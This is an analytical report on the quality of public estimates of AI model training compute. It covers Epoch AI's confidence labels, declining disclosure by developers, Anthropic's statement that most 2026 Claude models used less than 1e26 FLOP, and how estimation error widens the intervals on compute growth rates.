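The Speculative share rose from none of the models in 2023 to 6 of 11 in 2025, while the High-precision share stayed between 25% and 28%. So most of the deterioration on this list happened among models that already lacked good evidence. In 2023 and 2024 Epoch could usually make a rough estimate for a closed model, but in 2025 it often could not give a number.

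The eight models without a compute figure are all graded Speculative, and leaving them out reverses the apparent trend. Among models that have a figure, the High-precision share rises from 25% (1 of 4) in 2023 to 36% (5 of 14) in 2024 and 43% (3 of 7) in 2025. The data seem to improve because the least documented models are left out. These numbers are small, and regrading one model would move the 2025 share by 14 percentage points, but the same effect will occur in any tally limited to models with a compute figure.

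Whether a model has a High-precision figure depends more on its developer than on the year. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of those has a High-precision figure, compared with nine of the 14 from other developers. All eight models without any figure come from OpenAI or Google.

At most seven of the 33 figures meet the stricter standard of confirmation. The estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 don't meet it because they need outside assumptions. The true number is probably lower than seven, because Epoch gives the January 2024 version of GLM-4 the same total as the June version, and the June figure depends on an unsourced guess about the model's size. The Llama 4 Behemoth figure is also preliminary, because Meta was still training the model when Epoch made the estimate.

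Epoch also found 22 models that it believes fall below 1e25 FLOP, though it could not rule out that they reached it. For some, the estimate's uncertainty range extends past that threshold. For others, Epoch had no estimate and knew only that the model ranked high on a leaderboard and that its developer had enough chips for a run of that size.

### Models that drop out of the count

Epoch AI made an early attempt to count the missing models in April 2024. It found 81 models with an estimate above 1e23 FLOP and listed 86 more that might exceed that level but had no usable training details. To compile the second group, staff took models published since 2022 with unknown compute and removed fine-tuned versions of other models and any model with fewer than 3 billion parameters or fewer than 10 billion training data points. They then checked the rest by hand for signs that the compute was below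 1e23 FLOP, such as modest hardware or weak performance.

On that count, 49% of the possible large-scale models had a compute figure. Some of the 86 models without one may have used less than 1e23 FLOP, which would make the true share higher. The 81 models with a figure included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, whose figures are unconfirmed, so the share with a confirmed figure was lower than the share with any figure. Adding the 86 also moved Anthropic and Alibaba up the ranking of developers.

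Epoch can later add a low-confidence estimate for a model that had no training-compute figure. Claude 3 Opus had no figure in April 2024, and Epoch has since inferred 1.6e25 FLOP from its test scores. Filling gaps this way improves coverage but lowers the average quality of the recorded figures, even if developers disclose as much as before. The share of low-confidence records can therefore rise because developers disclose less, because Epoch's staff fill more gaps, or both.

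Models with downloadable weights keep the share of well-documented records high in the database as a whole. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, which are one of the two inputs to the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, and the developer often states the number of tokens. But few of these models are at the frontier. In April 2024, 38 of the 81 large-scale models were downloadable, and 86% of those had used between 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP. The largest, Falcon-180B, had used 3.8e24 FLOP, about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. Llama 3.1-405B closed most of the gap three months later, but the gap has since widened again. Grok 4 used about 150 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public.

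The share of confirmed figures therefore depends on which models are counted. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on a February 2026 copy of Epoch's data, lists 95 notable models released in 2025. Customers could use 45 of them only through an API, a connection to the developer's servers. The next largest category was models that anyone may download and use without restriction. A share calculated over all 95 would mix the two categories and be a poor guide to the handful of very large models that determine the frontier trend.

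Epoch AI notes in its projections of how many models will pass regulatory thresholds that models trained with less compute are less likely to count as notable or to have public documentation. The well-documented small models in the database are therefore not a representative sample of all small models.

In the AI Index, reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford HAI considers this an understatement of the real growth, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of several of their most resource-intensive models. Recorded training compute has kept rising over the same period, largely because outsiders estimate it when developers don't disclose it, so the recent points on the compute chart depend on the estimators' assumptions.

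### Calculating a yearly share

Neither Epoch AI's documentation nor the AI Index gives the share of frontier models with confirmed compute, or with each confidence label, for each year. Anyone can calculate it from Epoch's public file:

1. Download all_ai_models.csv from Epoch AI and note the date, because staff add older models and revise existing records.
2. Keep the rows marked true under "Frontier model".
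3. Check that each row has a value under "Training compute (FLOP)". The field "Training compute estimation method" is no substitute, since Epoch AI counts 1,449 records with a method and only 1,429 with a figure.
4. Group the rows by the year in "Publication date".
5. For each year, divide the number of rows with each label under "Confidence" by the total number of rows.
6. For the confirmed share, count the rows where the estimation method shows that the developer reported the total. This is the minimum. Adding the other rows labelled Confident gives a maximum, and the "Training compute notes" field helps to settle the cases in between.

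The maximum is too high because Epoch labels some figures Confident even when it had to guess the utilization. The minimum is too low because it excludes models like PaLM, whose training compute can be calculated directly from published parameter and token counts.

Analysts also have to decide how to count blank cells. The *Data Dictionary* of an outside project that uses Epoch's file lists "Unknown" as a fourth value for confidence and treats a blank frontier field as false. Dropping the unknowns would raise the share of every other label.

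The frontier field depends on a ranking by recorded compute, so an overestimate can put a model in the frontier group and an underestimate can keep it out. Models with no estimate, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, would be left out however much compute they used. Repeating the count for the 521 models marked "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP" gives a useful comparison, because that field also covers models without figures. Models with no compute value should stay in the denominator as unconfirmed.

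Comparing downloads from two dates would distinguish changes in disclosure from changes in the database. The copy of Epoch's frontier file that DataHub dates to 19 March 2026 has columns showing when staff created and last modified each record. These columns help identify records that staff have edited since Epoch redefined its labels in June 2024, but they do not show what changed.

### Broader measures of disclosure

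Several groups have measured how much developers disclose without looking specifically at Epoch AI's compute figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they publish about their flagship models. Nine of the indicators concern compute, including the hardware, the amount of computation and the energy used. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

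The fall in the average score overstates the change. According to the project's own website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), the 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, and it raised the standard for what counts as disclosure. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI also entered the index for the first time, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the average would have been about 49, so roughly half of the fall comes from adding them.

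Other results do point to less openness. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stated in 2024 that its flagship model took 6.00e23 FLOP to train, but it gave no figure in 2025, even though it still had one of the three highest scores in the index.

The decline has not been continuous, either. The index's average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after its authors began asking companies to submit reports about themselves. Wan and colleagues write that several companies first disclosed their training compute and hardware in those reports. New disclosures accounted for about half the points that AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer received, and none of the three has a model above 1e25 FLOP on Epoch's list. Disclosure can therefore improve across the industry even if developers keep the largest training runs secret.

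One of the main ways to estimate training compute is from the number and type of chips used, so it matters whether developers disclose their hardware. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, May 2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Software searched each model's description, paper and code for signs of the training chips, and a language model judged the unclear cases. The search found no sign of the chips for more than 40% of the models.

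Even the other 60% may be of limited help in estimating compute. The search counted a reference to CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, as strong evidence of Nvidia chips, but such a reference does not show how many chips the developer used or for how long, and it may refer to running the model instead of training it. Ríos and colleagues note that Epoch lists the training hardware for 38% of the closed models it considers notable, and that the share of developers who reported it themselves must be lower. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither discloses which chips trained which model. An outsider who knows a company's total stock of chips still has to guess how fast the chips used in a particular run were.

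Published breakdowns by year cover other kinds of disclosure. According to Stanford HAI, developers of notable models released their training code as open source about as often as they withheld it in 2020, but in 2025 they withheld it for 80 of 95 models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) sorts 754 notable models from 2010 to early 2025 by whether the developer published energy use or emissions, published something from which others could estimate them, or published neither. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models. By the first quarter of 2025, most models had no disclosure. The paper suggests that the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 may have set off the decline by encouraging more commercial and proprietary models.

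The timing matches the change in compute disclosure, but the categories differ too much for these percentages to measure that change. A model counts as indirectly disclosed if its developer either published compute data or released the weights, and weights alone do not reveal how much data the training used. The categories also understate how much can be learned about older models. Luccioni and colleagues place only 17% of the models from 2010 to 2018 in the indirect group, but they acknowledge that many papers from those years described the training data and the number of passes through it. Epoch can often calculate the compute from such details.

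Their data also show disclosure by usage. Among the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, one had direct environmental disclosure in May 2025 and three had indirect disclosure. Open models may be numerous, but models with no disclosure handled 84% of the text.

### How far apart the estimates are

Secrecy also widens the gap between different estimates of the same model's training compute. For Llama 2-70B, which is well documented, two methods differ by only about 9%. For GPT-4, Epoch AI's estimate and the total implied by OpenAI's reported goal of 100 times GPT-3's compute differ by a factor of 1.5.

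Estimates of GPT-4's training compute agree partly because they share a source. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives the same chip count and training time but attributes them to leaked data that SemiAnalysis analyzed, so it adds no independent evidence. Including a conflicting report of only 10,000 chips widens the range of possible totals to a factor of four.

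The gap is wider for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released two years later. The central estimates from its test scores and its hardware differ by a factor of four, and the high end of the hardware range is nine times the test-score estimate. At 5x annual growth, compute takes about ten months to rise by a factor of four, compared with three months for a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI made both GPT-4.5 estimates, so the difference comes from the methods.

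This uncertainty also makes it unclear which 2025 model used the most training compute. If the benchmark figure of 6.4e25 FLOP is right, GPT-4.5 used only slightly more than Gemini 1.0 Ultra had 14 months earlier. If the central hardware estimate of 2.6e26 FLOP is right, it used five times as much as Gemini but still less than Grok-3, which came out the same month. At the top of the hardware range, it would have used more than both Grok-3 and Grok 4, giving OpenAI the record for 2025.

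For some later models, outsiders have offered only comparisons. In September 2025 Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but it gave no total for GPT-5. Epoch based this conclusion on how OpenAI had probably divided its effort. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model quickly, and new post-training methods could match a larger model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute, a figure Epoch calls rough. The same analysis puts o3's training compute at less than three times GPT-4's, or below about 6e25 FLOP. Epoch's list gives a minimum of 1e25 FLOP, so o3 has a sixfold range and no central estimate to enter in the database.

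## What later disclosures show about outside estimates

Outsiders can check an estimate of training compute only when the developer reveals something about the same model, which developers rarely do. In the most important case, on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

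### What Anthropic disclosed

The statement covers some models that advanced the frontier of AI capability and says that many used considerably less than 1e26. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification by McCandlish that the bound includes post-training. A bound on pretraining alone would not have ruled out a large amount of additional compute for reinforcement learning.

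Anthropic gave no total for any model and did not name the models below the bound. "Most" could mean just over half, and the year's releases included both small models such as Haiku 5.5 and large ones such as Fable 5.2. The company also did not say which public estimates it meant or how far off they were.

Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 1e26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

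Epoch AI defines frontier models by training compute, so a Claude model trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, under a fifth of the compute recorded for Grok 4, could be among the most capable models of 2026 without being a frontier model. Claude Opus 4.6 may be an example. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page, it ranked second in capability among the 155 models Epoch tracked when it came out in February 2026.

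### Comparison with Epoch AI's records

Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP ends in mid-2025, so it includes none of the models that Anthropic's statement covers. The closest entry is Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, which Epoch lists at 1.5e26 FLOP, with a probable range of 5e25 to 2e26.

The statement could still be used to check that entry if a 2026 model was built from Opus 4. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, guesses that Opus 4.8 was, in *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*. If Nesov is right and Opus 4.8 used less than 1e26 FLOP, including the compute used to train its starting model, as Epoch counts it, then Opus 4 did too, and its recorded figure is at least 50% too high. The true value could still lie within Epoch's range. Nesov acknowledges evidence against a shared pretraining run but does not find it decisive.

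Anthropic's statement is also relevant to Epoch AI's projection that about 30 models would exceed 1e26 FLOP by the start of 2027, because most of Anthropic's 2026 releases will not count toward those 30. The projection could still be right if other developers trained enough large models, but few of them publish the compute totals needed to check it.

### Nesov's estimate for Claude Opus 4

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic pretrained the Opus 4 series with about 3e26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, he accepted that this figure was probably about four times too high for several Opus models and worked out which of his assumptions might have been wrong.

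| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing power, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Share of chip capacity used when serving customers | 60% to 70% | about 40% |

The formula for counting operations turns the parameters and tokens into totals:

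earlier: 6 × 650e9 × (120 × 650e9) = 3.0e26 FLOP

revised: 6 × 450e9 × (60 × 450e9) = 7.3e25 FLOP

An H100 performs about 2e15 FLOP/s in 8-bit format and half that in 16-bit. At 40% utilization, the earlier total would take 50,000 chips 87 days in 8-bit format, and the revised total would take 25,000 chips 84 days in 16-bit. The revised total is about a quarter of the earlier one, which is consistent with using half as many chips at half the speed for about the same time.

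Nesov had assumed 8-bit training partly because Nvidia designed its Rubin chips to favor 8-bit arithmetic. They run it 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit, compared with twice as fast on older chips, which suggested that Nvidia's largest customers wanted to train in 8-bit.

The last row of the table uses separate evidence, Anthropic's prices and profit margins, which give a clue to a model's size because larger models cost more to run. A model half as large would fit the same prices and margins only if Anthropic used its chips much less fully, at about 30% of capacity. Nesov instead spread the correction over several assumptions.

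The revised total is unconfirmed. Nesov chose the new assumptions to keep it under Anthropic's bound, and many other combinations would fit equally well. For example, training a model with 650 billion active parameters on 25 tokens per active parameter would take 6.3e25 FLOP.

Nesov made the same correction to his other estimates. He had expected Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has postponed to January 2027, to take about 6e27 FLOP in 8-bit format. He now expects about 1.5e27 in 16-bit, also a factor of four lower. Estimates for a company's models share an error when they all rely on the same wrong assumption about its methods.

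Nesov thinks that the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, used more than 1e26 FLOP, which is consistent with the word "most" in Anthropic's statement. An earlier comment under the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* put Mythos at about 1.3e27 FLOP. It assumed 300 megawatts of chips, enough for about 200,000 H100s, running in 8-bit format for three months at 40% utilization. With 16-bit training, the same hardware and time would give about 6e26 FLOP. Anthropic's statement can't be used to check either figure.

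### Reactions to the lower figures

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 1e26 FLOP to identify the models they regulate. McCandlish argued that this threshold alone could miss capable models. As IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 1e25 FLOP for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

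On LessWrong, backslashN worried about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the grounds that every cluster big enough to exploit them would be monitored. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A assumes, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier and a pause could not last as long.

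Nesov answered that whether a monitoring threshold can still work depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. If Fable 5 took 3e26 FLOP in 16-bit format, and methods developed since then make training about three times as efficient, a developer would still need about 1e26 FLOP to match it. The 3e26 figure and the threefold gain are both guesses, so Nesov explains how a threshold might still work but doesn't establish that it does.

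### How much the bound can show

Suppose a database had a Speculative record of 3e26 FLOP for a model that turned out to have used less than 1e26. The label's 90% interval runs from roughly 1e25 to 9e27, so the true value could be comfortably inside it. If errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value is below 1e26 depends on the record's label as follows:

| Recorded figure (FLOP) | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
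|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5e26 | 27% | 39% | 42% |
| 3e26 | 5% | 22% | 30% |
| 1.3e27 | under 0.1% | 3% | 11% |

One true value below 1e26 would therefore be unremarkable for a Speculative record of 3e26, but several such overestimates would be much easier to explain by shared error than by bad luck. If four such records had independent errors, all four true values would be below 1e26 less than 1% of the time. If the four shared a single error of the same typical size, this would happen 30% of the time.

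Anthropic's remark that public estimates were typically too high suggests a shared error, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of the estimates were independent. If Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all came from one pretraining run, an outsider who overestimated that run would be wrong about all three models. Those three wrong records would come from a single mistake, which is weak evidence about how well the same method works for other companies.

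### Earlier checks

In March 2025, Anthropic contacted the writer Ethan Mollick about his article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and told him that the model would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Epoch AI's figure of 3.4e25 FLOP is consistent with this, but the agreement is not independent confirmation because Epoch AI based its figure on Anthropic's comments.

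Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how much a remark about cost can move an estimate. In June 2024, when the model came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned $100 million as the cost of current models. In January 2025 he wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions. To convert these amounts into compute, assume $2 per hour for an H100 running at 1e15 FLOP/s and 40% utilization:

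- $100 million buys 7.2e25 FLOP.
- $50 million buys 3.6e25 FLOP.
- $20 million buys 1.4e25 FLOP.

If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, applying the $100 million figure to Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given an estimate two to five times too high. Epoch's recorded figure of 3.6e25 is at the top of the corrected range. At $4 per chip-hour, which is closer to what large cloud providers charged at the time, the corrected range would be 7e24 to 1.8e25, and Epoch's figure would be too high by at least a factor of two. Amodei's remark is too vague to show whether Epoch's figure is accurate, because it does not define the cost of training. Epoch may also have used the remark in making its estimate.

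Epoch's cross-validation of benchmark imputation gives a cleaner comparison, because Epoch left each known total out of the calculation. Of the seven published estimates, five were too high and two too low, and the geometric mean ratio of estimate to known total was about 1.4. This is weak evidence of bias, because if overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, at least five of seven independent estimates would be too high 23% of the time. The seven are also not fully independent, since two concern Llama 3 405B.

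The method made its largest error on DeepSeek-V2, overestimating the model's training compute by a factor of 4.6. DeepSeek had designed the model to be cheap to train. If Anthropic is also unusually efficient, as McCandlish believes, the method should overestimate the compute used for its models too.

### Why estimates for Claude could run high

Anthropic's December disclosure included data that help explain such errors. Kaplan published each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text before post-training, along with its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. He set OpenAI's figures beside them. Each company measured loss on its own text, so only comparisons within a company are meaningful. 机器之心 gives these values:

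| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |

The three Sonnet models improved by more than ten points with no measurable change in pretraining loss. An outsider who saw only the scores might have concluded that Anthropic had pretrained a larger model each time. Post-training also uses compute, so total training compute probably rose somewhat, but the amount cannot be inferred from the scores. Epoch's records show a slight fall, from 3.6e25 FLOP for the first model to 3.4e25 for the last. If the two models share a pretraining run, the later total should be at least as large, although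 the difference is well within the error of both estimates.

Benchmark scores can even rank two models' training compute in the wrong order. OpenAI's o3 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch estimates that o3 took less compute to train. Epoch avoids this mistake by not applying benchmark imputation to reasoning models. But reasoning models have become harder to distinguish from others, and most leading models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

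Estimates based on a company's spending can be too high for a different reason, which is that the money may also go to serving customers, experiments or other models. Josh You of Epoch AI found, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 1e26 FLOP costs about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The budget is therefore compatible with a single run far above or far below 1e26 FLOP.

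### What developers choose to reveal

These cases are not a random sample. In March 2025 and again in December 2026, Anthropic volunteered information showing that outside estimates were too high. It had reasons to, because a low figure makes the company look efficient and supports its argument for a lower regulatory threshold. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure also has a competitive downside but considered the issue too important to keep the information secret.

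A developer that used more compute than outsiders estimated might stay silent, because the true figure could bring its model under a regulation. Or it might announce the figure to impress investors and customers, as xAI did with the size of its computing cluster. Selective disclosure could therefore make overestimates look more or less common than they are, and there are too few known cases to tell which.

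McCandlish pointed out that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data, so its statement about overestimates is direct evidence only about Claude. If Anthropic gets more from each operation than other companies do, outside estimates could be several times too high for Claude but roughly right for Gemini or GPT.

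## How random error widens the interval on a growth rate

Outside estimates of one company's models may all be wrong in the same direction, as they seem to have been for Claude. Other errors are independent, since a wrong guess about one developer's utilization doesn't affect the estimate of another developer's chip count. Independent errors make some estimates too high and others too low, so they largely cancel in a line fitted through many models. The error that remains makes the growth rate less certain.

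### The standard error of the slope

Let t be a model's release date in years, t̄ the average release date, and y the logarithm (base 10) of its recorded training compute. The slope of the least-squares line is:

b = Σ(t − t̄)y / S, where S = Σ(t − t̄)²

Any error in y therefore enters the slope multiplied by (t − t̄)/S. Errors in the compute estimates for the first and last models change the slope much more than errors for models released near the average date, which hardly affect it.

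Recorded values depart from the line for two reasons. Developers train models of very different sizes at the same time (true scatter), and the record may differ from the compute that the developer actually used (estimation error). If the two are independent, their squares add:

standard error of b = √(true scatter² + estimation error²) / √S

Both terms in the numerator are standard deviations in orders of magnitude. The 90% interval for the slope b is b ± 1.645 standard errors, and raising 10 to the power of each endpoint gives the interval for the annual growth factor.

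For n models spaced evenly over T years, √S is roughly T × √(n/12). Doubling the period therefore halves the standard error if the number of models stays the same. Halving the standard error without changing the period takes four times as many models.

### An illustrative example

Suppose that developers release 20 models at even intervals over four years. Training compute grows 5x a year, which is a slope of 0.70, and the true scatter is 0.3 orders of magnitude. These numbers are invented but plausible for a group of frontier models. For this spacing, S is 29.5 and √S is 5.43.

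If all 20 records are Confident, the estimation error has a standard deviation of 0.29, calculated earlier from the label's width. The combined scatter is √(0.30² + 0.29²) = 0.42, and dividing by 5.43 gives a standard error of 0.077. The 90% interval for the slope is 0.70 ± 0.13, which corresponds to growth of 3.7x to 6.7x a year.

| All 20 records are | Estimation error | Combined scatter | Standard error of slope | 90% interval for growth |
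|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.30 | 0.055 | 4.1x to 6.2x |
| Confident | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.077 | 3.7x to 6.7x |
| Likely | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.125 | 3.1x to 8.0x |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.176 | 2.6x to 9.7x |

Even with exact records, the interval runs from 4.1x to 6.2x because the models differ in size. With Speculative records, it is about three times as wide on a logarithmic scale, and the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.7 to 8.8 months.

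Each Speculative record could be wrong by a factor of 31, but the growth rate fitted to these records is uncertain only by a factor of about 1.9, because independent errors partly cancel and the fit spreads the remaining error over four years of growth. Matching the precision of 20 Confident records would take about 114 Speculative records over the same four years, or 20 Speculative records spread over about nine years.

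The multiplier of 1.645 applies when the size of the scatter is known. An analyst who has to estimate it from the same 20 points should use 1.73, which makes the intervals about 5% wider on a logarithmic scale.

An error also changes the fitted growth rate more when it is near the end of the series than when it is in the middle. If the recorded compute of the last model in the example is 31 times too high, the rate rises from 5x to 6.3x. The same mistake in one of the two middle models changes the rate by about 1%. A more realistic disagreement is the one over GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI's chart of notable models puts at 2.1e26 FLOP, over three times the 6.4e25 on its list of models above 1e25. A difference of that size in the last of the 20 models would raise the rate from 5x to 5.4x.

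### Comparing only two models

People often describe growth by comparing two well-known models. With two records three years apart, one Confident and one Speculative, the standard error of the slope is:

√(0.29² + 0.91²) / 3 = 0.32

If the records imply growth of 5x a year, the 90% interval is 1.5x–17x. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the Speculative record, and replacing the Confident one with an exact figure would only narrow the interval to 1.6x–16x. These intervals describe growth between the two models. Using the pair to measure the general trend adds uncertainty from true scatter, because either model may have been unusually large or small for its time. With a scatter of 0.3, the interval becomes 1.3x–19x.

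GPT-3 and GPT-4 are a real example of such a pair. Their recorded training compute implies growth of 4.5x a year over 2.8 years. The confidence labels alone give a 90% interval of 1.2x to 16x a year. If the hardware reports for GPT-4 are right, the totals calculated from them earlier narrow this to between 4.3x and 5.4x.

### Epoch AI's May 2024 study

In a May 2024 study, Epoch AI applied this kind of fit to 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the analysis by Sevilla and colleagues two years earlier. Epoch calculated intervals with a bootstrap, repeating the fit on 1,000 random resamples of the data.

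| Models | Period | Annual growth | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Frontier models (top ten at release) | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
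| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |

The study also tested for breaks in the trend, but these figures come from single straight lines.

The appendix describes the intervals as 80% intervals in its text but labels them 90% in its column headings. The slope formula can help settle which is right for notable models. The study's cross-validation gives a mean squared error of 3.27, so a typical model lies about 1.8 orders of magnitude from the line. On Epoch AI's later list, the release dates of notable models up to May 2024 have a standard deviation of about 3.3 years. With 333 models, √S is then about 60 and the standard error is 0.030. This gives a 90% interval of 3.7x to 4.6x, which matches the published one, while an 80% interval would be 3.8x to 4.5x.

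Intervals on growth rates are directly comparable only when they cover the same percentage. In a separate analysis of what drives the growth of training compute, Epoch AI reports a rate of 4.2x, with a range of 3.7x to 4.6x. The ends of this range are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so it is an 80% interval, although it looks similar to the interval for notable models. The corresponding 90% interval would be about 3.6x to 4.8x.

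The growth rate for frontier models has a narrower interval than the rate for all notable models, even though it is based on fewer models. The notable group mixes very large language models with small academic systems, while the frontier group includes only the ten largest models at each date, which excludes most of the small ones. This halves the scatter to about 0.9 orders of magnitude, which more than makes up for the smaller sample.

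### Why the short window is so uncertain

The estimated growth rate for February 2022 to May 2024 is close to the long-run rate, but its interval is about nine times as wide on a logarithmic scale, mostly because the period is short. Over 2.3 years, growth of 4.4x a year raises compute by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is less than a notable model's typical distance from the trend line.

The later list has about 140 notable models from this window. If they were spread evenly, the standard deviation of their dates would be 0.66 years, a fifth of the figure for the full period. The narrower spread makes the standard error five times as large, and having fewer models multiplies it by another 1.5. The resulting interval is 1.8x to 11x, close to the published one.

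Epoch AI took the similar central estimates as a sign that the earlier trend had held. They are consistent with that, but an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x is also consistent with a sharp slowdown or a large acceleration. Even if every record in the window were Speculative, with independent errors, those errors would account for only a quarter of the squared scatter, so exact compute figures would narrow the interval by only about 13% on a logarithmic scale. Exact figures would also do little to narrow the interval for the full sample of notable models, so the rising share of low-confidence estimates widens that interval only slightly through random error.

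Among frontier models, the true scatter is smaller, so estimation error matters more. In the illustrative example, replacing Speculative records with exact ones would narrow the interval by more than two-thirds.

### What a bootstrap measures

To bootstrap a list of 333 models, an analyst draws from it at random 333 times, putting the model back each time. Some models appear two or three times in the new sample, and about 37% do not appear. The analyst fits a line to this sample, records the slope, and repeats the process. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the slopes give a 90% interval.

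The variation among the bootstrap slopes shows how much the result depends on which models are in the database. It includes the effect of estimation error, because a record that is far too high pulls the line up in some samples and is absent from others. Unlike the simplest version of the slope formula, this kind of bootstrap does not assume that all records have equally large errors, which is an advantage if recent estimates are less accurate than older ones.

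For hundreds of models, the two approaches produce similar results. Epoch AI later used the standard error for 428 notable models to calculate an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. This is slightly narrower on a logarithmic scale than the 2024 interval, roughly as expected from the larger sample.

Hesterberg (2014) warns in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* that the common percentile interval is too narrow for small samples. For a simple average of 20 values, it is about 7% narrower than the standard small-sample interval, and for five values it is about 30% narrower. Epoch AI fitted a line to just five models, OpenAI's flagship GPT series, and found growth of 10.9x a year with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch AI calls this trend extremely noisy, and even that interval may be too narrow.

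Some records also describe the same training run. Epoch AI's list includes PaLM and three models that Google built from it, all at 2.5e24 to 2.7e24 FLOP. It also has GPT-4 at 2.1e25 and GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2e25. If the GPT-4 figure is wrong, the Turbo figure is probably wrong by the same factor, but an ordinary bootstrap treats the two as independent. If every run in a database appeared twice, the true interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as the calculated one on a logarithmic scale. Analysts can avoid this error by resampling whole families of models instead of individual records.

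Like the standard error, a bootstrap does not capture error that the estimates share. If every estimate since 2023 were double the true value, the slope from each resample would shift by roughly the same amount, and the spread among the slopes would barely change.

### Counting the same error twice

Scatter calculated from recorded figures already includes random error, so an analyst should not add the label's error to it again. In the example with Likely records, the points would lie about 0.68 orders of magnitude from the line, which already includes an estimation error of 0.61. Adding 0.61 a second time would widen the interval from 3.1x–8.0x to about 2.6x–9.4x.

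Sevilla and colleagues counted some estimation errors twice. In their bootstrap, they multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for uncertainty. They chose that range because it matched the differences they had found between two estimation methods, but the recorded figures already contained such errors. The effect was small, because the random factor has a standard deviation of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Adding it to a scatter of 1.8 orders of magnitude widens the interval by about half a percent.

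Adding Speculative errors in the same way would widen the interval much more for frontier models, because they lie closer to their trend line. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the line for frontier models rises 4.8x a year and accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. If the models were spread evenly over five to seven years, their scatter around the line would be only 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude. Adding a Speculative error of 0.91 to a scatter of 0.4 would make the interval 2.5 times as wide.

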